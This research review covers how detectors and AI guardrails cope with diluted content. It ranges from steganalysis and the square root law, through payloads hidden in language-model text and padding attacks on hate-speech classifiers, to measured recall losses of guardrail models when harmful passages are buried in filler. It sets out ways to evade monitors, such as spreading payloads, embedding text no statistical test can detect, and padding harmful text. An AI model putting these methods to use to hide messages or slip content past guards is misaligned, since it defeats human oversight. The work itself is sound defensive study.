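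Ker assumes a detector that estimates how full each picture is, with some random error. The sender has to fill a certain fraction *B* of the total capacity. They can fill a few pictures completely, put a little in every picture, or choose something in between. The best choice for the sender depends on how the warden combines the scores:

- If the warden counts how many pictures have a positive estimate, the sender should concentrate the payload, because a full picture counts no more than a barely positive one.
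- If the warden averages the estimates, only the total payload matters, so spreading and concentrating are equally risky.
- A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the scores are with the best-fitting hidden payload and with none. Against this test, the sender should concentrate a large payload but spread a very small one as thinly as possible.

Ker tested these rules on batches of 10 to 4,000 pictures from a collection of 14,000, with a simple hiding method. The average was generally the best rule at these batch sizes, though the likelihood ratio test seemed likely to do better in larger ones. Ker also tried joining all the pictures into one large image and running the detector once, which did slightly worse than averaging separate scores.

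Detection was still poor with 10 pictures at *B* = 1%, 100 pictures at 0.3% and 1,000 pictures at 0.1%, but it quickly became reliable as Ker added more pictures. In all three cases, the number of pictures multiplied by *B*² is about 0.001. Detecting a payload at a tenth of the rate therefore took about a hundred times as many pictures, as the square root law predicts.

Later experiments produced a different result for concentration. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol, 2019) tested six ways of spreading a payload over batches of 2 to 200 images at the same average rate. Filling a few randomly chosen images was the easiest strategy to detect, and the best detectors made almost no errors on it in batches of about 10 images or more. Spreading the payload evenly was harder to detect. Three strategies that took each image's content into account were the hardest, but even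 these became almost fully detectable at around 100 images. That fits the law, since at a fixed rate the total payload grows in proportion to the batch size.

One reason for the difference may be that Ker assumed a payload raises the score by the same amount in every picture. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) point out in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* that this assumption is not true of modern machine-learning detectors.

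Zakaria and colleagues also compared ways of combining the scores when the warden doesn't know which strategy the sender uses. They trained a classifier on the distribution of scores in each batch, using examples of all six strategies. Its average error was about 2 percentage points lower than that of the mean or the maximum, and 0.8 points higher than that of a classifier trained only on the strategy the sender was using. The test did not include any strategy that was missing from the training data.

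The sender can also use a detector to decide where to put the payload. Dworetzky and Fridrich measured how much this helps with batches of 16 to 4,096 images, keeping the warden's average error at 20%. When the sender and warden used the same detector, and the sender changed each image's score equally where possible, the safe payload grew as *n* to a power between about 0.77 and 0.85. At 0.85, quadrupling the batch multiplies the safe payload by 3.2 instead of 2. The payload can grow this fast because the detector barely responds to some images, whatever they contain, and larger batches give the sender more of these images to use.

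The advantage generally shrank when the warden used a different detector from the sender's, even a weaker one. In one pairing where the sender had the weaker detector, the exponent fell to 0.50, as in the original law. With a more aggressive spreading strategy, it fell as low as 0.13. A warden therefore benefits from a detector that the sender can't consult, even if it is no better than the sender's.

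### False alarms across a collection

A much simpler rule is to flag a whole collection if any object in it tests positive. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) describes this as the typical practice. The rule produces many false alarms in large collections. With 200 harmless images and a false positive rate of 1% per image, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A warden who watches 1,000 innocent users with 200 images each would flag about 870 of the users.

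*Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) reviews methods that avoid this problem by comparing users with each other. They represent each user by the statistical features of all their images and look for the user who differs most from the rest. Comparing users also reduces the need for training examples that match the users' cameras and software, because the other users' images serve as the baseline.

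Pooling can also make a small error in a detector serious. In Ker's main test, the detector overestimated the payload in clean images by an average of 0.018% of an image's capacity. For some other types of image, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed, the error was 0.5% or more. If single scores had a standard deviation of 1%, the average over 100 images would have a standard deviation of 0.1%. An error of 0.5% would then be five standard deviations, and the warden would flag nearly every innocent collection.

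Collecting more images makes this worse, because averaging reduces random errors but not a systematic one. Ker proposes calibrating the detector on clean images of the same type. A test that allows for an unknown bias can still find a concentrated payload, because the images filled with it form a separate cluster. It can't find a payload spread evenly over all the images, because the scores are identical to those produced by a bias of the same size.

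### Payloads in text from language models

These experiments all used images, so their accuracy figures do not apply to text. Text is also a much smaller cover. Each of Ker's test pictures has about 266,000 pixels, while even a long chatbot answer has a few thousand tokens.

The theory applies to text, but language models make its main exception much more realistic. A model computes the probability of every possible next token, so a sender who runs the model knows the exact distribution of its output, whereas nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. In principle, the sender can therefore embed a payload without changing the distribution of the model's text, and then no statistical test can detect it, however long the text is. This guarantee only covers comparisons with the model's ordinary output. If the sender claims that a person wrote the text, a warden may still notice that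 it doesn't look like human writing.

A payload that disturbs the token probabilities leaves evidence, and the amount depends on the length of the text and the embedding rate. Suppose each token adds 0.0002 to D. At a 1% false positive rate, the inequality used by El-Arsh and colleagues limits recall to 11% for 100 tokens and 33% for 1,000 tokens, and sets no limit for 10,000. If the sender halves the embedding rate, each token contributes about a quarter as much evidence, so the warden needs four times as much text. Short answers with a low embedding rate are therefore the hardest to detect, and a warden may have to pool many answers from the same source.

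The limits Li and colleagues found for watermarks involve the same square root. If the model's uncertainty about the next word doesn't shrink as the text grows, a detector needs more than roughly √*n* marked tokens. Unlike a warden looking for an unknown payload, a watermark detector has the secret key and knows what pattern to look for.

Calibration is likely to be difficult too. A model's token probabilities depend on the prompt, the model version and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A warden who guesses the temperature slightly wrong would see a small deviation in most tokens, much like the bias in Ker's detector. Longer texts would then make false alarms more likely.

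### What carries over to moderation

The calibration results carry over most directly, because they concern the scores and not what the scores mean. The harmless article about poisons in the previous section has this kind of bias, which will cause more false positives if a monitor adds up evidence over many such articles. The monitor's operator can measure the bias on harmless texts of the same type and length. The tests on image size also suggest reporting false positives and misses separately for each range of lengths, since overall accuracy can stay the same while both change.

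The square root law itself carries over only to monitors that combine weak evidence from a whole text. If such a monitor is well calibrated, an account that keeps producing slightly suspicious texts should become easier to identify over time.

Moderation has a large advantage over steganalysis because a harmful passage in ordinary language has to make sense to its reader, while a hidden payload only has to make sense to someone with the key. A monitor that can interpret the text as well as that reader can recognise the passage by its meaning, however much harmless text surrounds it. The sentence that names the murderer is as clear in the film magazine's 3,000-word review as it would be in a short one.

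Harm also has little to do with message length. Steganalysis measures a payload in bits, and a sender limited to fewer bits communicates less. In content moderation, one short sentence can contain everything a reader needs to cause harm, so forcing someone to shorten the harmful text does not necessarily reduce the harm.

The main difference is that steganalysis looks for statistical departures from normal covers, while moderation looks for harmful meaning. A harmful answer can be statistically typical of the model that produced it, and poems, dialect and computer code can look statistically unusual without being harmful. Experimenters in steganalysis also know which covers contain a payload, whereas people who label texts for moderation often disagree about which ones are harmful.

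## How does moderation of human writing cope with mixed and long text?

Websites automatically moderated people's comments long before anyone monitored chatbots. Most of the research covers short posts and gives each one a single label, harmful or harmless. Studies that mix harmful and harmless text show that a trained classifier can treat harmless words as evidence that a text is safe. The statistical model of sums and maxima leaves out this problem, because in that model harmless text only adds noise.

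### Friendly words and classifiers that add up evidence

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven classifiers of hate speech and personal attacks from papers published in 2017 and 2018. They then added 10 to 50 unrelated, harmless words to each hateful post in the test sets. The tweets averaged about 20 words, so after a typical addition the original tweet made up only about 40% of the text. A human reader would still have recognised the posts as hateful.

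The table gives each classifier's F1 score on the hateful class when the added words were common English ones. Only the hateful posts changed, so the drop in the third column comes entirely from lower recall.

| Classifier | Original posts | Words added | Words added, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
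| Neural network on words, hateful tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Neural network on words, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Neural network on words, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Second type of neural network on words, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The last classifier barely changed because it sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. Most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive, and friendly words are not a sign of offensive language.

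Gröndahl and colleagues added padded copies of the training posts to the retraining data. This restored most of the lost performance in the other six classifiers, although the test used the same kind of padding as the training.

Logistic regression is the simplest illustration of how friendly words help a hateful post evade detection. The classifier learns a weight for each word, positive if the word is more common in hateful posts and negative if it is more common in harmless ones. It adds up the weights of the words in a post, plus a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the post is hateful. Suppose a hateful post has a total of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Adding thirty friendly words with a weight of −0.1 each leaves the weights of the hateful words unchanged but lowers the total to −1 and the probability to 27%.

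This is worse than the dilution in the statistical model, because padding now lowers the total in direct proportion to its length as well as adding noise.

Even words that a classifier doesn't know can lower the total. One of the seven had learned to associate unknown words with harmless posts, and on average more than 40% of the words in the merely offensive tweets were outside its vocabulary. It classed 89% of those tweets as non-hateful, which made it seem unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones.

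Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that classifiers judge a post by the "prevalence" of hateful material when they should judge it by the "presence" of such material. Adding hateful material to an ordinary post makes it hateful, but a hateful post may still be harmful after someone adds ordinary material to it. They suggest going back to keyword rules, which look for hateful words and ignore everything else.

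Moderation that reacts only to the presence of offensive words can also rate harmless text as toxic. Inserting a swear word into the sentence "I love you" raised its toxicity score from Perspective, Google's moderation tool, from 0.02 to 0.77.

### Rules that stop harmless text from lowering a score

Spam filters had the same weakness more than twenty years ago, when spammers could get past them by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. Malware detectors have it too, and most work on a strict remedy comes from that field. The remedy is a monotone classifier, whose score can never fall when someone adds content.

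The simplest way to build a monotone classifier is to forbid negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that training then pushes the weights of features typical of harmless files towards zero, so nothing added to a file can make it look safer. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves a converse, that any classifier that resists added content can be interpreted as monotone if its features are suitably processed. Features that measure proportions are usually unsuitable because added content can raise or lower them. For example, the harmful share of a text falls with every harmless word added.

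In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured how much monotone rules reduce detection performance on 224,965 Android apps. Their detectors represent each app as a set of features, such as the permissions it requests. The paper shows that an ordinary neural network on such data also begins by summing features, so harmless ones can cancel harmful ones before later layers process them.

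With a maximum in place of the sum, an attacker who knew the model could still get 99.5% of the detected malware past it. Added features could no longer lower any of the network's internal values, but they could raise the ones that count as evidence that an app is safe. The final layer also had to be monotone before the success rate fell to zero for all five kinds of attacker in the tests.

Making detectors monotone worsened their performance on apps that nobody had tampered with. A linear detector lost 23% of its F1 score, a tree-based detector lost 37%, and a standard neural network lost 65%. The design that Herzog and colleagues propose, which combines the maximum with a monotone final layer, lost 20%, falling from 48.1 to 38.4, but still scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors they tested.

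These percentages are for malware, but the reason for the loss also applies to text. A monotone classifier has to ignore evidence of innocence, even when it is genuine. Suppose a film review says the gardener is the murderer, and the next sentence explains that this is a false lead from the trailer. An editor would pass the review, but a monotone monitor that flags the first sentence must also flag the two together.

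Like the maximum rule, a monotone monitor needs a higher threshold for long texts. Its guarantee also depends on scoring each feature separately. A language model interprets each sentence in the context of the others, so an added sentence can change how it interprets the rest. To get the same guarantee, an operator would have to run the model on each piece separately, losing the context that makes it better than a word list.

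### Harmful sentences in a long list

Newer language models can read a long text at once and don't simply add up word weights. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested whether dilution still affects these models. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked a model to return the numbers of the harmful ones.

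The sentences averaged about 30 tokens and came from three datasets of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the length of the list from 600 to 6,000 tokens (around 200 sentences) and the harmful share from 5% to 50%. They ran 128 random trials for each setting on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, three general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen and Mistral on lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, with similar results.

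As a baseline, each model judged the sentences one at a time. The models found most of the harmful sentences but wrongly flagged many harmless ones. Recall ranged from 71% to 98% across models and datasets, while precision ranged from 28% to 59%. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech dataset, though only 38% were hateful.

To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell. The drop in recall is the stronger evidence that dilution impairs detection, because a smaller share of harmful sentences reduces precision anyway.

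#### How many, but not which

When a model read sentences one at a time, it flagged far too many. In long lists, it flagged about as many sentences as were harmful, but it often chose the wrong ones. For example, if a model flags 20 sentences in a list with 20 harmful ones and only 10 of its choices are correct, the count is right but its recall and precision are both 50%.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together gives a model a better idea of how many harmful ones to expect, but not enough evidence to identify them. The model may instead compare the sentences and flag only those it judges worst, which would shorten its answer without making its ranking accurate. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a monitor can flag a plausible number of passages without finding the right ones. Watermark detectors can similarly detect a signal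 without locating it.

A monitor that flags a whole text whenever it finds one harmful sentence is less likely to miss a text that contains many. If it has a 50% chance of finding each harmful sentence, and its errors are independent, it misses a text with ten of them about once in a thousand times, but it misses half of the texts that contain only one. The experiments included no completely harmless lists, so they don't show how often such a monitor would flag a harmless text.

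#### Does detection get worse when half the text is harmful?

According to the abstract, performance peaks when 25% of the text is harmful and declines when harmful content is very sparse or dominant. In the results section, however, precision and recall on harmful sentences kept improving up to a harmful share of 50%, and only macro-F1 levelled off or fell. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding harmful sentences and for finding harmless ones. The abstract also gives the lowest harmful share as 1%, while the experiments start at 5%.

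Macro-F1 can peak when 25% of sentences are harmful, even if a model's flagging rates for harmful and harmless sentences stay the same. The table shows this for a hypothetical model that always flags 50% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones.

| Harmful share | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 63% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.69 |

As the harmful share rose, the real models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences but became worse at recognising harmless ones. The peak at 25% alone is not evidence that they find harm best at that share, and a monitor's operator has no reason to expect mostly harmful texts to escape detection.

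#### Position and type of harm

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested how the position of harmful sentences affects recall, using lists of 1,500 tokens in which 25% of the sentences were harmful. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had the highest recall when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and the lowest when they were in the last third. Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the datasets. Putting all the harmful sentences in one third makes about 75% of that third harmful, so the test measures the effect of where a dense block is placed. The results might be different for a lone harmful sentence.

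The models found explicit harm, such as a slur or an insult, more easily than implicit harm, which a reader has to infer. This gap appeared even when they read sentences one at a time. In a test on offensive language with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, Qwen 2.5 found 87% of the explicit cases and 59% of the implicit ones. The gap also appeared in long lists.

All these tests used random sentences with no connecting discussion. This isolates the effects of text length and the share of harmful content, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that it may make the task easier, because the model doesn't have to follow a conversation. It also removes context that could help the model, such as an angry reply to a veiled insult. The three models are small and date from 2024, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size. Researchers have tested dedicated guardrail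 models separately.

### Labels on passages and labels on whole posts

Classifiers struggle to locate harm partly because most training data doesn't show where it is. An annotator labels a whole post as toxic or not. For span labels, the annotator highlights the words that make the post toxic.

Labelling a whole post does little to teach a classifier which words matter. If a post contains three insults, the classifier can get the label right by recognising only one. It can also rely on words that merely tend to appear in toxic posts. If the film magazine labelled its old reviews as "spoiler" or "no spoiler", a classifier might learn that long plot summaries usually contain spoilers, without learning to recognise a spoiler. The problem is worse for longer texts, where a single label covers thousands of words instead of thirty.

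*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the toxic words in online comments. Annotators highlighted these words in 10,629 comments that others had already judged toxic, and 91 teams tried to predict the highlights. The best system trained on the highlights had an F1 score of 70.8. Some teams instead trained a classifier on whole-post labels and then calculated which words had most influenced its output. The best of these systems scored 59.9, and random guessing scored 12.2.

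A model trained on whole-post labels therefore learns something about where the toxic passages are, at least in easy conditions. The conditions were easy here because the comments averaged about 200 characters and most of the highlighted passages were single words such as "stupid" or "idiot". A follow-up study, *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), also found that training on spans worked best, but described the results from whole-post labels as surprisingly promising.

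Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, repeated the comparison on the competition's data and on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. They also trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The table gives the best F1 score for each approach on posts already known to be toxic.

| Approach | Competition data | HateXplain | Trained on HateXplain, tested on competition data | Trained on competition data, tested on HateXplain |
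|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on spans | 64.4 | 74.9 | 27.5 | 42.8 |
| Trained on whole posts | 57.6 | 54.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Ready-made word list | 46.1 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |

Span labels helped most on HateXplain, where the model trained on them found 80% of the toxic text, compared with 57% for the best method based on whole-post labels. But most of the benefit disappeared on unfamiliar data, where the ready-made word lists did best. A model trained on span labels learns where harm appears in the kind of post it has seen, which may not help on a different platform. Word lists avoid that problem but can't find harm expressed in ordinary words.

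A model that is good at locating harm can still be bad at detecting whether a post contains any. The span-trained model in the HateXplain test highlighted something in 88% of the harmless posts. Schouten and colleagues then put a whole-post classifier in front of it and passed it only the posts the classifier labelled toxic. This reduced the share of harmless posts with highlights to about 19%, but it also lowered the F1 score on toxic posts from 74.9 to 59.5, because the classifier missed some of them.

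Some toxic posts have no harmful passage to highlight. In about 6% of the competition's training posts and 20% of its test posts, no word was highlighted by a majority of annotators. Some of these cases arose because annotators disagreed, but in others the insult comes from the sentence as a whole. Many teams reported very poor results on such posts, because their systems tended to highlight something anyway.

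### Videos and human moderators

Research on hateful videos has the same problem with labels. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods still rely mostly on labels for whole videos or snippets. It proposes scoring each frame using the images, sound and text, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant moment and a user who appeals can see the evidence.

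*CLARA* (2026) splits a video into clips based on its spoken utterances, because a single representation of the whole video can lose a brief hateful moment. It then combines the clips before judging the video, because some hateful meaning emerges only across several clips. Memes pose the same problem when the image and caption are harmless separately but hateful together.

It is unclear whether human moderators also miss more in long texts. Pavlopoulos and colleagues expect highlighting to help moderators find objectionable passages faster, especially in long posts, but they didn't measure this. Their annotators made mistakes even in short comments. Some teams found that the annotators had missed toxic words, and had sometimes highlighted one occurrence of a word but not another in the same post. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is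 perfect.

Human reviewers can't correct everything a classifier misses. On sites with too many posts to read, moderators may see only the ones the classifier flags, so if it misses the one harmful sentence in a long post, they may never see that post.

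## How much do LLM guardrails miss when harmful text is diluted?

Dedicated guardrail models lose most of their recall when a lot of harmless text surrounds a harmful passage. In Chen and colleagues' LongGuard tests, average recall fell from 76.0% in texts of 256 words to 25.1% in texts of 32,768 words. Some guards lost almost all of their recall, while others lost fairly little. It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from dilution and how much from length itself.

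### The test

Chen and colleagues padded both safe and unsafe passages with Wikipedia text, doubling the total length in steps from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the passage at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Each passage appeared once with random Wikipedia text and once with text on a similar topic. This produced 30,400 texts (19,200 prompts and 11,200 responses), of which 17,600 were unsafe.

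To make sure the filler was harmless, they ran several guardrail models over it and discarded every chunk that any model flagged. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the filler less likely to trigger a guardrail than ordinary harmless text, which includes articles about poisons and wars. False positive rates on real long texts could therefore be higher than in this test.

The tests covered 13 models in 15 configurations. Two of the models, both versions of Qwen3Guard, can return a third verdict, "controversial". Each was tested in a strict configuration, which counts that verdict as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts it as safe. The averages of 76.0% and 25.1% exclude the two loose configurations. When they are included, average recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0%.

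The table shows eight of the 15 configurations. All figures are percentages.

| Guardrail | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Safe texts passed, 256 words | Safe texts passed, 32,768 words | Unparseable outputs, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 | 39.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
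| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.1 | 36.9 | 16.9 | 86.3 | 54.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 89.1 | 0.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 6.5 |

The average fall of 50.9 percentage points means the guards missed about two thirds of the harmful texts they would have caught at 256 words. A fall in points can understate the loss for a guard that starts low. ShieldGemma and PolyGuard both lost about 41.5 points, but ShieldGemma ended up catching nothing while PolyGuard still caught half.

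Performance on short texts poorly predicts performance on long ones. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard differed by less than 3 points at 256 words and by nearly 69 points at 32,768. Guards also begin to decline at different lengths. At 4,096 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen did nearly as well as it had at 256, but WildGuard had already failed. A few guards recovered slightly at the longest lengths. Nemotron Guard V2 (not in the table), for example, rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768.

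### Safe texts and unparseable outputs

Averaged over all 15 configurations, the share of safe texts that the guards passed rose only slightly, from 86.7% to 88.0%, because two opposite trends largely offset each other. Chen and colleagues describe the change as a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3.

Eleven configurations passed more safe texts as length increased because they flagged fewer texts overall, both safe and harmful. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma flagged nothing, so it passed every safe text.

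The other four passed fewer safe texts. At the longest length, the software could not read a verdict from between 6.5% and 39.7% of their outputs. Chen and colleagues counted each of these outputs as a miss if the text was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe. This probably explains most of WildGuard's errors on safe texts at 32,768 words.

An operator has to decide whether to block a text when the guard's output can't be parsed. If unparseable outputs are equally common for safe and unsafe texts, blocking these texts would raise WildGuard's recall at the longest length to about 40%. But it would also block about 40% of the safe texts, so the guard would be no better than chance.

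Part of the lost recall occurs because the guard flags less of everything in long texts, safe or unsafe, which an operator could correct. Llama Guard 3 flagged 66.1% of unsafe texts and 7.9% of safe ones at 256 words, but 14.5% and 1.8% at 32,768 words. If its scores for safe and unsafe texts follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold on the longest texts until it again flagged 7.9% of safe ones would raise recall to about 36%. On this rough estimate, a separate threshold for long texts would recover 21 of the 52 percentage points lost, and the other 31 reflect a weaker ability to distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones.

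The false positive rates are also much higher than most services could accept. They averaged 13.3% at 256 words, while the developers described earlier calibrate their monitors to 1% or 0.1%. Calibrating the guardrails to those rates would lower their recall at every length.

### Where the passage is

Guards caught more harmful passages at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle. The gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384 words. Researchers have found the same "lost in the middle" pattern when language models answer questions about long documents.

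On responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 17.9 points, but harmful passages were easier to catch only at the beginning. Those at the end were about as hard to catch as those in the middle. This is a weakness for output monitoring, because an answer can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards check both ends of a prompt for the user's instructions but check mainly the start of a response for signs of safety.

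### Is the cause dilution or length?

Recall fell from 73.7% to 31.7% on prompts and from 83.5% to 33.6% on responses as the harmful share of the text dropped from above half to below 0.5%. But adding filler also makes a text longer, and the texts with the lowest harmful shares were the longest, so this comparison can't separate the effects of harmful share and length.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a control without filler by repeating each harmful passage until it reached the required length, which keeps the harmful share at 100%. Average recall fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a loss of 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points for the texts with filler. They concluded that dilution is the main cause of the drop and that length has a smaller effect.

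Repeating a harmful passage adds evidence as well as length, but this comparison assumes that only the length changes. A harmful passage of 128 words appears twice in a text of 256 words and 256 times in a text of 32,768. In the statistical model of sums and maxima, every segment of such a text is harmful, so the standardised shift of the sum grows with the square root of the length. A monitor that combined the evidence well would become more accurate as the text grew, yet the guards became less accurate. The effect of length alone may therefore be larger than 17.9 points, with the extra evidence offsetting part of it.

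Repetition can help a language model even when it adds no new information. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the same prompt twice in a row. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. They attribute the improvement to the way these models read from left to right, processing each word using only the words before it. When a model reads the second copy, it can use the whole of the first. They tested questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, but repetition should also help a guard that reads from left to right and answers immediately.

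Repetition can also reverse the verdicts of some small prompt classifiers (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so the control may be wrong in either direction. The control also contains no safe passages, so it can't show whether guards flag the repeated texts for being harmful or for being strange.

A cleaner control would keep a single copy of the passage and add length without adding content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this for tasks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They inserted filler between the information and the question, then masked the filler so that the model could not use it. With 30,000 masked tokens, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B fell by 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the task.

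Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are versions of these two models, so length alone could worsen their performance too. The effect may differ in size, because solving a problem takes more steps than recognising a threat. Larger models also did better in a similar test that used blank space as filler, where GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points.

The longest texts given to WildGuard probably exceeded its limit. It is built on Mistral 7B, which can process about 32,000 tokens at once, and 32,768 English words are usually more than 40,000 tokens. This limit doesn't explain WildGuard's failure on shorter texts, because its recall had already fallen to 2.3% at 16,384 words, which should fit.

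### What happens inside the guard

The best evidence for dilution comes from measurements inside six of the guards. A language model processes each token by combining information from the tokens before it. Attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. The model gives each token a score *s* and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

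The attention weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with a score 3 higher than a filler token's. Each harmful token then has about 20 times the weight of a filler token. The passage receives 91% of the attention when there are 200 filler tokens, but only 4.8% when there are 40,000.

To keep the passage's share constant, its lead in score would have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, according to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). In this example, the lead would have to rise from 3 to 8.3. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues found that the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged less than 6 in two Gemma models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. They also prove that if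 this difference has any fixed limit, each token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. According to *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), the same effect causes failures to find the right document in very long inputs.

Chen and colleagues traced the effect on the guards in three steps. They first measured attention at the last token before the verdict. As filler lengthened the texts from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. The texts were now 128 times as long, so the guards were still far better at finding the passage than they would be at the 1/*n* limit.

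They then looked at the margin, which is the guard's score for answering "unsafe" minus its score for answering "safe". The average margin shrank in all six guards. When a single text's margin fell below zero, the verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

In the repeated texts, attention to harmful content was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins did not fall systematically, so the attention mechanism doesn't explain why average recall in the repetition control fell by 17.9 points. That average covers more guards than the six in this analysis, including some that produced unparseable outputs.

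Attention, margin and recall also vary together across the six guards and eight lengths. All three fall as texts get longer, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations controlling for length. These were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The correlations are strong, but the 48 data points come from only six models, and other differences between those models could explain some of the pattern. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of cause.

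#### Hiding the filler

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of filler with an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. On texts of 8,192 words or more, they blocked the guards' attention to the filler, leaving only the harmful passage and the guard's standard instructions visible. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards flagged only 24.0% of the texts. Both conditions reduced the visible text equally, so the improvement came from preserving the harmful passage and not just from shortening the input.

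The 24.0% is still surprisingly high, because the harmful passage was masked from the guards and the filler had already passed a strict filter. Chen and colleagues don't explain it, but information about the passage may have leaked through other tokens, or the masking itself may have disrupted the guards. The intervention shows that filler interferes with detection, but some of the flags in the other two conditions may also have had little to do with the visible harmful text.

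#### A small group of attention heads

Models compute attention in many parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. The 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention to it. Chen and colleagues also ranked heads by how much more attention they gave to a harmful token than to a filler token. The heads that ranked highest across all lengths were mostly in the middle and later layers.

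The general-purpose models these guards are built on already have many of the same heads. Training a guard mainly strengthened those heads, which suggests that the training reuses an existing ability to find relevant text.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the attention that the selected heads gave to the harmful passage. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a twofold increase, 3.8 points with a fourfold increase and 6.4 points with an eightfold increase. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so the selected heads do contribute to detection. But even the eightfold increase produced less than a third of the 22.4-point gain from hiding the filler. The experiment also required the location of the harmful passage, which is not available to a deployed monitor. Chen and colleagues developed a version without that requirement, alongside their chunking method.

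### Harmless text can look like evidence of safety

Filler may also lower recall in ways other than loss of attention. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before a model answers it. The study compared five guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia documents added to each question.

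The documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on the questions, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They also changed 8.4% of verdicts on answers to the questions, even though the documents were in the prompt and the answers stayed the same. When She and colleagues checked 150 of these changes by hand, they judged that 64% were for the worse. An exchange classifier can therefore miss harm in an undiluted answer because of harmless text in the prompt.

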